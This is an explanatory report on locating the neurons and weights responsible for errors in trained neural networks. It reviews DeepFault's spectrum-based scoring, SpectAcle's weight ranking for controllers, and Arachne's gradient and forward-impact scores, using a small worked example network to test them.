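# Finding the neurons responsible for errors in deep neural networks

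## What does it mean to find a fault inside a neural network?

Fault localisation is the attempt to identify the parts of a neural network that are responsible for its errors. These parts are usually neurons, the small computing units that make up the network, or weights, the adjustable numbers on the connections between neurons. A localisation method takes a trained network, along with inputs the network classifies correctly and inputs it gets wrong, and ranks the neurons or weights by how likely each is to be responsible for the errors.

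Engineers want such a ranking mainly because the usual remedy, further training, is expensive and may well not fix the mistake that prompted it. New training data costs money to collect and label, and retraining optimizes for overall accuracy. *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit sign. An engineer who discovers that mistake would like to correct it by changing a few weights, without affecting anything else the network does. Researchers call this a repair, and they first have to decide which weights to change.

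The name and much of the method come from software engineering. So do some expectations that a neural network does not meet.

### Neurons, weights and the loss

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation for that input. A common choice of f is ReLU, which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged, so a ReLU neuron is often off (a = 0). Neurons form layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as pixel values, one or more hidden layers transform it, and the output layer gives one score per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so the answer is right when the margin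 is above 0 and wrong when it is below 0.

An algorithm sets the network's weights during training. It runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. It then uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed the same. If a weight has a gradient of 3, raising it by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003, so the algorithm lowers that weight a little. It raises weights whose gradient is negative, and repeats the whole process many times.

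Sohn and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing in ten classes. Even with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, the network had 79,400 weights. It classified 89.3% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly and got about 1,070 wrong. Fault localisation is the attempt to find which of the weights, if any in particular, are responsible for those errors.

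### How programmers localise faults in code

A programmer with a faulty program usually has a set of tests, each of which runs the program on some input and passes if the result matches the expected one. The most studied way to locate the fault, spectrum-based fault localisation, also records which parts of the program ran during each test. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) describes the standard form. For each program element, such as a statement, the tool counts the passing and failing tests that ran it, and the passing and failing tests that did not. A formula turns these four counts into a suspiciousness score, and the programmer reads the code from the highest score down.

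Suppose a payroll program passes 18 of its 20 tests, and only the two failing tests run the line for overtime on public holidays. That line therefore ranks as the most suspicious. The ranking is misleading if the actual mistake is in an earlier line that every test runs and that stores the holiday dates wrongly. Even then, the overtime line is a sensible place to start reading.

Another approach is to alter the code and see how the test results change. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, explain the reasoning behind one such method, called MUSE. Altering a faulty element may fix it, so it tends to turn failing tests into passing ones, while altering a correct element mostly breaks tests that used to pass. The payroll line scores highly on the four counts because it ran when tests failed, but it would score highly under MUSE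 only if changing it improved the test results.

All this seems to carry over easily to a neural network, with neurons or weights in place of statements and labelled inputs in place of tests. An input passes if the network classifies it correctly and fails if it doesn't (many papers, including *Arachne*, call these positive and negative inputs). Eniser and colleagues believed they were the first to try this with neural networks.

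### Where the comparison with code breaks down

A test may run only some lines of a program, but every neuron in a network computes a value for every input. To count "active" neurons, a researcher therefore has to choose a minimum activation.

The larger problem is that nobody wrote the faulty weight. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can normally say what it should have been, because somebody intended it to do something. No document records the proper value of a weight of −2, and a second training run with the same settings could settle on different weights. This makes localisation hard to check, since there is no list of known bad weights to compare a ranking with. Sohn and colleagues therefore created a known bad weight. They picked one fairly influential weight at random, added noise to it until at least 0.1% of the test inputs changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and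 tested whether their method could find it. It seems to me that most of this literature leaves open whether a weight altered in this way resembles whatever causes the ordinary errors of an undamaged network.

Some error is also normal. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021) point out in *DeepLocalize* that a wrong output doesn't prove a network has a bug, as it would for an ordinary program, because no trained classifier is guaranteed to be right every time. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) and *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) make the same point in nearly the same words. Sometimes the label itself is doubtful. In a set of airline tweets that Sohn and colleagues used, each sentiment label comes with a figure for how confident the human labellers were. If a network disagrees with a label that people were unsure about, the network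 may not have a fault.

Each output adds up contributions from many neurons, so Eniser and colleagues think that naming a single defective neuron "has limited value". They instead select a group of neurons from the top of the ranking. These neurons also contribute to correct answers, so a change that removes one error can easily introduce others.

Sohn and colleagues question whether "fault" is the right word and call the question philosophical. They note that people introduce some faults into networks just as they do into code, for instance by choosing the wrong layer. But the misclassifications the researchers want to repair are expected, given the nature of machine learning. They keep the word for convenience and say explicitly that they do not mean to settle what a fault in a network is.

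Other writers use it more loosely. Eniser and colleagues use "defective" to mean undertrained. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses "faulty neuron" for any unit that its method implicates, together with that unit's weights and bias. You, Mo and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* that the methods they selected define a fault as an incorrect prediction, which is the symptom rather than its source. It is safest to read "faulty neuron" as a neuron that some method has ranked as likely to be responsible for errors, and to leave open whether anything is wrong with it.

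### Mistakes in the program, and errors of the trained network

Researchers use the term "fault localisation" for two different jobs. One is debugging the program that builds and trains a network, where the fault is a person's mistake, such as a wrong layer, an unsuitable activation function or a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the training steps). DeepLocalize, built by Wardat and colleagues, monitors activations, weights and loss during training and reports the layer and stage at which they go wrong. On 40 buggy models from the forum Stack Overflow and the code-hosting site GitHub, it detected a problem in 34 and located it in 21. The deepmufl tool, by Ghanbari and colleagues, works on the finished model but is also designed to find programmers' mistakes. It applies 79 kinds of small alteration, such as swapping a layer's activation function, and ranks the layers by how the model's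 answers change. It ranked the buggy layer first for 53 of 109 Stack Overflow bugs. Results were less encouraging in an independent comparison, *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which ran four other tools on 33 faults. The best tool had an average recall of 0.33, meaning that it named about a third of the mistakes in the known fix, and 0.55 when the researchers also accepted other fixes that worked as well. On a similar benchmark, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.91 for the language model GPT-4 and 0.61 for the best of the older tools. Classifiers that learn fault types from training records can do poorly on unfamiliar programs. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.469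 when the classifier had already seen other runs of the same programs, but 0.279 when the programs were new to it, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

The other job, and the subject of this report, is to find the neurons or weights behind a trained network's errors when nobody suspects the program. You et al. make the same distinction between program repair, which changes source code, and model repair, which changes the weights. They collected 36 approaches to model repair and grouped them by the level at which they operate. Some retrain the whole model on the assumption that the training data was lacking. Others are based on the assumption that a layer or structure was poorly learned, and 14 on the assumption that particular ill-trained neurons are responsible.

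That last assumption can be false. A network trained without images of snow-covered stop signs might misclassify one even if none of its neurons is worse trained than the rest. A localisation method will still rank some neuron first, because it sorts neurons by a score.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Localisation methods can disagree about the same network. The network below is a made-up example with few enough numbers to check the disagreement by hand. Nobody trained it, and its behaviour is not evidence about real networks.

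It has three neurons, h1, h2 and h3, in its last hidden layer, and it chooses between two classes, A and B. All the inputs belong to class A. The margin m is the score for A minus the score for B:

m = 0·h1 − 2·h2 + 2·h3 + 0.5

The answer is correct when m is above 0. There are four passing inputs, P1 to P4, and two failing inputs, F1 and F2.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Contribution of h2 | Contribution of h3 | Margin m | Answer |
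|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | +4 | 2.5 | correct |
| P2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | +4 | 2.5 | correct |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +2 | 2.5 | correct |
| P4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | +4 | 2.5 | correct |
| F1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −4 | +2 | −1.5 | wrong |
| F2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −4 | +2 | −1.5 | wrong |

h1 contributes 0 in every row because its weight is 0, and every row includes the constant 0.5. The margin for P1 is −2 + 4 + 0.5 = 2.5. P3 has the same margin, from 0 + 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. For the failing inputs, the margin is −4 + 2 + 0.5 = −1.5.

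### What a suspiciousness score might mean

A high suspiciousness score marks a neuron or weight as probably responsible for errors, but "responsible" is ambiguous. An engineer might want to know what accompanies the error, where a change would reduce it, or what produces it. In the small network, these questions have different answers.

Eniser and colleagues describe their scores in terms of correlation, which identifies neurons that accompany the error. A neuron is more suspicious the more closely its activity matches the pattern of failures. Here h1 matches perfectly, since it is 1 on both failing inputs and 0 on all four passing ones. But its weight is 0, so its value has no effect on the margin. It may respond to some feature of the failing inputs, such as a shadow across the picture, that also disturbs the other two neurons. An engineer could use h1 to detect this error, but switching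 h1 off would not correct it.

Repairing a network requires knowing where a change would help. Sohn and colleagues state this as the aim of localisation in *Arachne*, which looks for weights that, if changed, are likely to push the network's behaviour in the desired direction. In the small network, the weight on h1 is a good candidate, even though h1 contributed nothing to the error. Raising that weight from 0 to 2 moves the margin on both failing inputs from −1.5 to 0.5, so both answers become correct. The passing inputs keep their margin of 2.5, because h1 is 0 on all of them. The repair is therefore complete, at least on these six inputs.

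Humbatova and colleagues found something similar in training programs. They searched for changes other than the known fix that improved a faulty model at least as much, and found at least one for 22 of their 33 faults. Averaged over the whole set, there were about 53 alternatives for each fault that researchers had planted and about 20 for each real one. Their evidence concerns settings such as the learning rate, not individual weights, but the same reasoning should apply to weights. If many different changes remove an error, the success of one of them is weak evidence of where the error came from.

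An engineer looking for the source of the error can rule out h1, which leaves h2 and h3. On the failing inputs, h2 takes 4 off the margin, but it never takes off more than 2 on the passing inputs. h3 adds only 2 on the failing inputs, compared with 4 on three of the passing inputs, but it also adds only 2 on P3, which passes. The table doesn't show how much each neuron matters, so the engineer has to run an experiment, holding one neuron at a chosen value, letting the rest of the network run, and checking whether the answer changes. Even a clear result would only apply to this layer, because the value of h2 on the failing inputs depends on weights earlier in the network, and those weights depend on the training data. How far back the engineer should look depends on what they can change.

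## How do spectrum-based methods score neurons?

Spectrum-based methods count how often each neuron is active when the network is right and when it is wrong, then turn those counts into a suspiciousness score. Later methods followed the approach of DeepFault, a tool built by Eniser and colleagues. DeepFault ranks neurons using only their activations and the network's outputs. It does not use the weights, which keeps the method simple but also causes its main weakness.

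### DeepFault step by step

The tool first classifies each neuron as active or inactive by comparing its activation with a fixed threshold, which Eniser and colleagues describe only as "predefined". When Rashedi and Schupp rebuilt the method in 2025 for *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, they set the threshold to 0, so any positive activation counted. They expected higher thresholds to be useful in networks where most neurons fire on most inputs.

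DeepFault then runs the test inputs through the network and keeps four counts for each neuron:

- AP, the number of passing inputs on which the neuron was active
- AF, the number of failing inputs on which it was active
- NP, the number of passing inputs on which it was not active
- NF, the number of failing inputs on which it was not active

These four counts are the neuron's hit spectrum, and they add up to the number of inputs.

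Only neurons in the hidden layers get a spectrum. Eniser and colleagues leave out the input layer because it holds the data, which they treat as correct. They leave out the output layer because its neurons only add up the last hidden layer's outputs and so, in their view, have limited influence. Excluding the output layer is debatable, because raising its weight on h1 from 0 to 2 corrected both errors in the small network of the previous section.

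The counting happens one class at a time, because inputs of the same class tend to produce similar activation patterns. For the digit 7, the passing inputs are the 7s that the network classifies correctly, and the failing inputs are the 7s that it misclassifies. This can leave few failures to count. A network with 96.6% accuracy on 10,000 test images makes about 340 errors, or an average of 34 per digit. Rashedi and Schupp describe a variant of DeepFault that also divides each class's errors by the wrong answer, so that 7s misclassified as 1s and 7s misclassified as 9s get separate counts.

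A formula turns each spectrum into a score, and DeepFault sorts the neurons by score and keeps the top k. It breaks ties in favor of neurons in deeper layers (nearer the output), on the grounds that these learn more meaningful representations of the input. Later extensions apply the same kind of counting to whole pathways of neurons.

### Three formulas from software debugging

Eniser and colleagues tried three formulas that programmers already used. With F for the number of failing inputs (AF + NF) and P for the number of passing inputs (AP + NP), they are:

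Tarantula = (AF / F) / (AF / F + AP / P)

Ochiai = AF / √(F × (AF + AP))

D* = AF³ / (AP + NF)

Tarantula compares the share of failing inputs on which a neuron is active with the share of passing inputs on which it is active. If a neuron is active on 80% of the failing inputs and 20% of the passing ones, its score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Equal rates give 0.5, and a neuron that is active on at least one failing input but no passing inputs gets 1.

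Ochiai multiplies the share of failing inputs that activate the neuron by the share of the neuron's activations that occur on failing inputs, then takes the square root, which gives the formula above. D* divides a power of AF by the number of inputs on which the neuron is active but the network succeeds, or inactive but the network fails. The exponent is adjustable. Eniser and colleagues chose 3, one of the values that software researchers most often explore.

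All three formulas raise a neuron's score for activity on failing inputs and lower it for activity on passing inputs, but they can rank neurons differently. Suppose there are 100 passing and 10 failing inputs. Neuron X is active on 2 of the failing inputs and none of the passing ones, while neuron Y is active on 9 failing and 10 passing inputs. Tarantula ranks X first (1 against 0.9), while Ochiai (0.65 against 0.45) and D* (66 against 1) rank Y first. X gets the highest possible Tarantula score because it is never active on a passing input, even though it is active on only 2 of the 10 failing ones.

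These formulas are not specific to neurons. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) uses Tarantula, Ochiai and other formulas to rank the pixels of a single image. The method masks random sets of pixels and counts how often the network's answer changes.

### The scores of the small network

With a threshold of 0, the three neurons of the small network have these spectra and scores:

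| Neuron | AP | AF | NP | NF | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8/0 |
| h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.632 | 2.67 |
| h3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.577 | 2 |

For h2, the Tarantula score is (2/2) / (2/2 + 3/4) = 1/1.75 = 0.571, and the Ochiai score is 2/√(2 × 5) = 0.632. D* has no finite value for h1, because h1 matches the failures exactly and the denominator is 0. A tool would have to treat that score as the highest possible. All three formulas therefore rank the neurons in the order h1, h2, h3. The rankings agree because each neuron is active on both failing inputs, so only AP varies.

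So the most suspicious neuron is h1, even though its outgoing weight is 0. Any formula could make this mistake, because it uses only the four counts, which don't include the outgoing weight. If the weight were 0.1, h1 would slightly counteract the two errors, and if it were −0.1, h1 would slightly worsen them. All six answers would stay the same in both cases, so h1 would keep its spectrum and its score of 1. The counts show that h1 accompanies the errors, but not whether it helps to produce them, works against them or does nothing.

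The yes-or-no count also discards the size of each activation. On the failing inputs, h2 is higher than on any passing input and h3 is lower than on most of them. These differences turn the margin negative, but the count misses them with a threshold of 0 because a 1 and a 2 both count as active. h2 ranks above h3 only because it is 0 on one input, P3. Without P3, the two neurons would tie under every formula. The ranking also depends on the threshold, and a threshold of 1 would put h2 first.

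An error can also arise because a neuron is inactive. For example, a neuron whose activation raises the score of the correct class might be active on every passing input but inactive on every failing one. Its AF is then 0, so all three formulas give it the lowest possible score, 0, even if its inactivity is the only cause of the errors.

### How Eniser and colleagues tested the rankings

Nobody had a list of the faulty neurons, so Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault indirectly. They reasoned that if the top-ranked neurons were badly trained, inputs that strongly activate them should cause the network to make errors.

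The experiments used six trained networks. Three classified MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and had five to eight hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons each. Their accuracies ranged from 95% to 96.6%. The other three were convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, and classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with accuracies from 70.1% to 76.1%.

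For each test, the researchers started from images the network already classified correctly. They computed how each suspicious neuron's activation would change with each pixel, averaged these gradients over the k suspicious neurons, and moved the pixels in the direction of the average. No pixel could move by more than 10% of its range. They then recorded the network's accuracy and loss on the altered images. Since the original images were all classified correctly, an accuracy of 0.2 means the alteration caused errors on 80% of them. As a baseline, they did the same with randomly selected neurons.

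Some of the resulting accuracies are below. Each figure for a formula comes from 100 altered images, and each figure for random selection comes from 500.

| Network | k | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
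| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 dense layers of 128 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The losses mostly follow the same pattern. On the MNIST network with eight layers and k = 1, the loss was 7.35 for Tarantula, 8.23 for Ochiai and 6.36 for D*, compared with 3.66 for random selection. On the CIFAR-10 network in the last row, the loss was above 12 for both Tarantula and Ochiai.

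Tarantula and Ochiai beat random selection on all six networks, and Eniser and colleagues found the difference statistically significant for every k. D* was significantly better than random selection only on MNIST, where it still had one poor result, an accuracy of 0.50 against 0.49 for random selection on the six-layer network with k = 1. On CIFAR-10 its results were not significantly different from random, but with k = 10 the neurons it chose changed fewer answers than randomly chosen ones on all three networks. The difference was only a percentage point on one of these networks, and another still classified all 100 altered images correctly.

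Eniser and colleagues attribute this to the neurons' location. On the CIFAR-10 network they examined, D* mostly chose neurons in the early layers, unlike Tarantula, and they observed that exciting deeper neurons is more likely to change the network's answer. The way they altered the images may also explain some of the failure. Their appendix reports that when they built images to excite the 50 neurons D* ranked highest, only 70% of those neurons became more active, compared with 94% for Tarantula and 91% for Ochiai. The results are therefore weaker evidence against D*'s ranking of neurons than they first appear.

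The effect of depth also makes the successes harder to interpret. Eniser and colleagues say they chose the random neurons to be spread across the layers much like the suspicious ones. But they report only one random baseline for each network and k, and on CIFAR-10 the formulas selected neurons in different layers, so a single baseline can hardly match them all. Some of Tarantula's advantage on CIFAR-10 might come from selecting deeper neurons.

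### What exciting a neuron can show

The experiment by Eniser and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that the neurons they identified are "actually suspicious" and have insufficiently trained weights. At most, it shows that exciting these neurons strongly enough changes the network's answer, which can also happen with a well-trained neuron. On the eight-layer MNIST network, exciting a single random neuron turned 61% of the correct answers into wrong ones, and presumably most of the neurons chosen this way had nothing wrong with them.

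Even the claim about influence is uncertain, because the researchers changed the pixels and then recomputed every neuron. Suppose h1 in the small network responds to a shadow across the image, and the same shadow raises h2 and lowers h3. An image altered to excite h1 will probably contain something like that shadow, and the answer may then change from A to B. h1 could therefore pass the test even if its outgoing weight were 0 and it had no effect on the answer. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the neuron's value directly and leave the image unchanged.

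The high-ranked neurons could also have done much better than random ones without having bad weights. For example, when a network misclassifies some 7s as 1s, the neurons that are active on those 7s but not on other 7s may well respond to a plain vertical stroke, which helps the network recognize genuine 1s. Altering a 7 to excite these neurons moves it closer to what the network classifies as a 1, so the output changes. This would also explain why random selection fell further behind as k grew. The gradients of ten neurons that respond to parts of the same digit push the pixels in a common direction, while the gradients of ten random neurons partly cancel out.

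Some of Rashedi and Schupp's results fit this explanation. They computed hit spectra only from images of one chosen class, the digit 0, and then altered images of other digits to excite the ten highest-scoring neurons. One MNIST network classified 63% of the altered digits as 0, and the researchers noticed that the images had begun to resemble zeros. The highest-scoring neurons apparently represented ordinary features of a zero.

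A more direct test would be to adjust the suspicious neurons and check whether the original errors go away. If those neurons are responsible, adjusting them should correct a good share of the failing inputs, and more than adjusting other neurons would. Eniser and colleagues left repair to future work.

### The claim of a 300-fold speed-up

Rashedi and Schupp mainly wanted to reduce the computation DeepFault needs. The original code computes its counts one neuron at a time. They replaced this with operations on whole layers, which graphics processors handle well, and they score only one chosen layer. To compute how to alter the images, they use only the part of the network up to that layer.

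For 9,000 images on a network with eight layers of 20 neurons, their program produced the altered inputs in 1.06 seconds, while their updated version of DeepFault took 322.24 seconds. On a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the times were 1.25 and 494.94 seconds. Their program computed the hit spectra alone about 14 times faster than the original code on the smaller network and just over 100 times faster on the larger one.

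These ratios compare different amounts of work, since DeepFault scores every hidden neuron and the new program scores only one layer. The programs also use different software libraries. The new one uses PyTorch, while DeepFault uses TensorFlow, and Rashedi and Schupp decided against moving it to PyTorch. With only 100 images, the gap is smaller, at about 1 second for the new program and 3.5 for DeepFault. It seems fair to say that hit spectra take little time to compute on modern hardware, but the ratio of 300 doesn't measure how much time a better algorithm saves.

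Scoring a single layer can also make the method succeed less often. On MobileNet, a compact image classifier with about 2.5 million parameters, they tried to turn images of other classes into the target class. Stopping at a very early layer, which left 464 parameters to consider, worked for 6.70% of images, while stopping at a later layer with 925,856 parameters worked for 60.22%. In further MobileNet runs, which they describe as using about half of the network, the success rate was again only about 7%. They don't explain the difference.

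These results don't show whether the ranking is right, because Rashedi and Schupp measured how many answers they could change and how quickly. Eniser and colleagues used the same kind of test. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest alternative for changing answers, alters an image to increase the loss without identifying suspicious neurons. It took 1.68 seconds for the 9,000 images and was the fastest method for 1,000 or fewer. It needed about three times as much memory on larger networks, but someone who only wants to fool a network still has little reason to locate suspicious neurons.

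### Counting influential weights instead of active neurons

In *SpectAcle*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same four counts and formulas to rank weights instead of neurons. Their counts record whether a weight was among the most influential in its layer, rather than whether a neuron was active. They planted the faults themselves, so they knew which weights a good ranking should put first.

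SpectAcle analyzes networks that act as controllers, which repeatedly read the state of a machine and decide what to do next. One sets the acceleration of a car that has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Nobody can label a single acceleration command as right or wrong, so engineers run the system for a while and check whether it meets its safety requirement. Each test is therefore a whole run made up of many decisions. SpectAcle uses all the decisions in a passing run, but only those up to the moment the violation begins in a failing run.

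At each decision, SpectAcle estimates every weight's forward impact, a measure that Lyu and colleagues take from Arachne. It is the absolute value of two numbers multiplied together:

forward impact = | share of the weight in its neuron's sum × effect of that neuron on the output |

SpectAcle calculates the share by multiplying the weight by the activation it receives, then dividing the result by the sum of the absolute values of all such products at that neuron. The effect on the output is a gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes as the neuron's activation changes. SpectAcle sorts each layer's weights by forward impact and treats the top k as "executed", as a test executes a line of code, and the rest as not executed. It then proceeds much as DeepFault does. It adds up the four counts, scaling those from failing runs so that a shorter run doesn't count for less, and applies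 Tarantula, Ochiai, D* or one of two other formulas.

Applying this rule to the three outgoing weights of the small network, with k = 1 and the margin as the output, changes the ranking. On P1 the products are 0, −2 and +4, so the forward impacts are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the weight on h3 counts as executed. The same weight has the largest impact on the other passing inputs. On F1 and F2 the products are 0, −4 and +2, so the weight on h2 counts as executed. It therefore has AF = 2 and AP = 0, which gives it a score of 1 under both Tarantula and Ochiai, while the weight on h3 gets 0. The weight on h1 never counts as executed, so it is no longer a candidate.

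This better identifies what produces the errors, because the count now reflects how much each neuron contributes to the output. However, the result depends on k. With k = 2, the weights on h2 and h3 would both count on both failing inputs and on three of the four passing ones, which would remove nearly all of the separation between them. The method also still only observes the network, so it doesn't check whether a different value of h2 would have changed the answer.

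### How well SpectAcle finds planted faults

Lyu and colleagues started with 13 pairs of a controller and a safety requirement. In every pair, the controller passed all 100 tests. The controllers had only 18 to 675 weights and operated the car, a fuel injection system, a steam condenser or a water tank. To create a fault, the researchers replaced one weight with a random value from a range somewhat wider than that of the controller's weights. They kept the altered controller if it passed between 10% and 90% of its tests. They then combined such changes to produce 6,067 faulty controllers, each with one to five altered weights.

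They then measured the share of altered weights that appeared at the top of the ranking, averaged over all cutoffs up to 20% of the weights. Random selection scores about 0.10 on this measure. With the best formula and a fairly small k, the version of SpectAcle that gives more importance to decisions close to the violation scored between 0.15 and 0.61 on the 13 combinations, with a median of 0.28. Over all benchmarks and formulas, every version of SpectAcle beat random selection by a margin the researchers class as large.

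Another version treats a weight as executed whenever its forward impact is above 0, which is close to DeepFault's rule for active neurons. SpectAcle also beat this version overall, by a medium margin. So counting only the most influential weights seems to help, and small values of k worked best. The one clear exception was one of the two requirements for the larger cruise controller, where the simpler rule scored about 0.26 and no setting of SpectAcle went above 0.23.

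These scores are well above chance but still leave an engineer with a long list to check. In 11 of the 13 combinations, more than 90% of the listed weights were unaltered on average. Much of this is unavoidable, since a list of 50 weights can't contain more than five altered ones if only five exist. But a perfect ranking would still have had a noticeably lower share of false entries. Lyu and colleagues state that SpectAcle can detect most of the faults, but judging by these averages, an engineer would probably have to read far down the list to find them.

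Their comparison of formulas also casts doubt on the earlier test. Tarantula was the worst of the five at finding altered weights, yet it changed the most answers on CIFAR-10 when Eniser and colleagues excited the neurons it selected. The best was Kulczynski2, which takes the plain average of the two shares that Ochiai multiplies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that Kulczynski2 gives more importance than Tarantula to activity on failing tests, without going as far as D*. For example, of the made-up neurons X and Y above, Kulczynski2 ranks Y first (0.69 against 0.60), while Tarantula ranks X first. The two studies used very different networks, and one ranked neurons while the other ranked weights, so the reversal could have other causes. Still, it gives some reason to think that a formula can be good at choosing neurons that change answers but poor at finding the weight that is wrong.

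The planted faults are probably easier for the method to locate than ordinary errors. Each fault changes one to five weights in a controller that previously passed every test, so a small set of responsible weights certainly exists. The faulty controllers also failed 10% to 90% of the tests, whereas the MNIST networks that Eniser and colleagues studied failed 5% or less. Running time could be another obstacle. On networks with fewer than 700 weights, SpectAcle took an average of about 190 seconds to compute forward impacts and another 42 seconds to compute the counts and scores.

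Lyu and colleagues ran the experiment that was missing from DeepFault. They tried to repair 12 of the damaged controllers by searching for better values of the weights that SpectAcle had listed. Eleven then passed all 100 tests, and the twelfth improved from 53 to 82. But for each controller they chose the shortest list that contained all the altered weights, which was only possible because they already knew which weights had been altered. They report no comparison with repairing an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

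## How do gradients point to faulty weights?

Training already computes the loss gradient of each weight, which resembles a suspiciousness score. Computing these gradients on only the failing inputs shows which weights, if adjusted, would reduce those errors fastest. Arachne, the repair tool from which SpectAcle took its forward impact measure, uses these gradients but doesn't rely on them alone, because a weight can have a large gradient without having contributed to the error.

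### What the loss gradient measures

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a weight as a product of two numbers:

loss gradient = activation the weight receives × rate at which the loss changes with the receiving neuron's sum

In the small network, the outgoing weights of h1, h2 and h3 all feed the margin m. A common loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to 0 when m is large and grows as m falls below 0. Its derivative with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m), which is −0.82 on the failing inputs, where m is −1.5, and only −0.08 on the passing inputs, where m is 2.5. Multiplying −0.82 by the activations on F1 or F2 gives gradients of −0.82 for the weight on h1, −1.64 for h2 and −0.82 for h3. All three are negative, so raising any of these weights would reduce the loss.

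To correct the two errors, an engineer has to raise the margin by more than 1.5. Raising the weight on h2 by a little over 0.75 is enough, because h2 is 2 on both inputs. The weight on h1 or h3 would have to rise by more than 1.5. Any one of these changes corrects both errors without breaking a passing input, although the example leaves out inputs of class B, which are the ones at risk. The gradient therefore shows which weight needs the smallest change, but it gives little evidence of which weight produced the errors, since changing any of the three would correct them.

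The second factor is the same for all three weights, so ranking them by gradient is the same as ranking them by activation. Something similar happens in the last layer of a network with many classes. With the usual loss, the second factor is p − 1 for the correct class and p for every other class, where p is the probability the network gives to that class. It is large in magnitude for the correct class and the class the network wrongly chose, and close to 0 for most of the rest. The largest gradients therefore belong to weights that connect highly active neurons to the two confused classes. An engineer who already knows which classes the network confused learns little more from the gradients than which neurons were active, which DeepFault already counts.

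### Gradients of weights and gradients of activations

The weight on h1 has as large a gradient as the weight on h3, even though it is 0 and h1 therefore contributed nothing to the margin. A weight's gradient depends on the activation it multiplies, and h1 is 1 on the failing inputs, so raising its weight would change the margin.

Backpropagation also gives the gradient of each activation, which is the rate at which the loss would change if the neuron's value changed and its weights stayed the same. For the last hidden layer, this is the outgoing weight times the same second factor. On the failing inputs, the two kinds of gradient are:

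| Neuron | Activation | Outgoing weight | Gradient of the weight | Gradient of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | −0.82 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 | −2 | −1.64 | +1.64 |
| h3 | 1 | +2 | −0.82 | −1.64 |

According to the last column, changing h1 would make no difference, raising h2 would increase the loss, and raising h3 would reduce it. This is a better guide to which neurons currently affect the answer. But the column leaves out each neuron's activation, so it gives h2 and h3 values of the same size, even though h2 takes 4 off the margin and h3 adds only 2. Multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight gives the actual contributions of 0, −4 and +2. Arachne's second score uses this product.

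### How Arachne combines two scores

Sohn and colleagues call their method bidirectional localisation because one score comes from running the network forwards and the other from backpropagating the loss. This description follows the 2022 version, which covers the weights of every layer.

Arachne starts with the failing inputs and an equally large random sample of passing inputs, since a trained network usually has far more passing inputs than failing ones. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight on both sets, then takes the absolute value. Because it does this after combining the inputs, gradients can cancel out if increasing a weight would reduce the loss on some failing inputs but raise it on others.

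It then computes the forward impact of each weight on both sets. For the weight w_ij from neuron i to neuron j, the formula is:

forward impact = (a_i × w_ij) / (sum of a_l × w_lj over all neurons l that feed j) × ∂O/∂a_j

Here a_i is the average activation of neuron i, and ∂O/∂a_j is the rate at which the network's output changes with the activation of the receiving neuron j. The first factor is the weight's share of that neuron's sum.

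Arachne's formula, as printed, keeps the sign of each product in the sum, so positive and negative contributions can cancel in the denominator. On the failing inputs of the small network, −4 and +2 add up to −2, which would give the weight on h2 a share of 2 and the weight on h3 a share of −1. These shares are hard to interpret. SpectAcle's version takes the absolute value of each product, and the calculations below do the same.

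For each of the two measures, Arachne compares failing and passing inputs with a ratio:

score = value on failing inputs / (1 + value on passing inputs)

The 1 prevents division by zero. The ratio is higher for weights that matter more to the errors than to the correct answers, which is the same idea behind spectrum-based methods.

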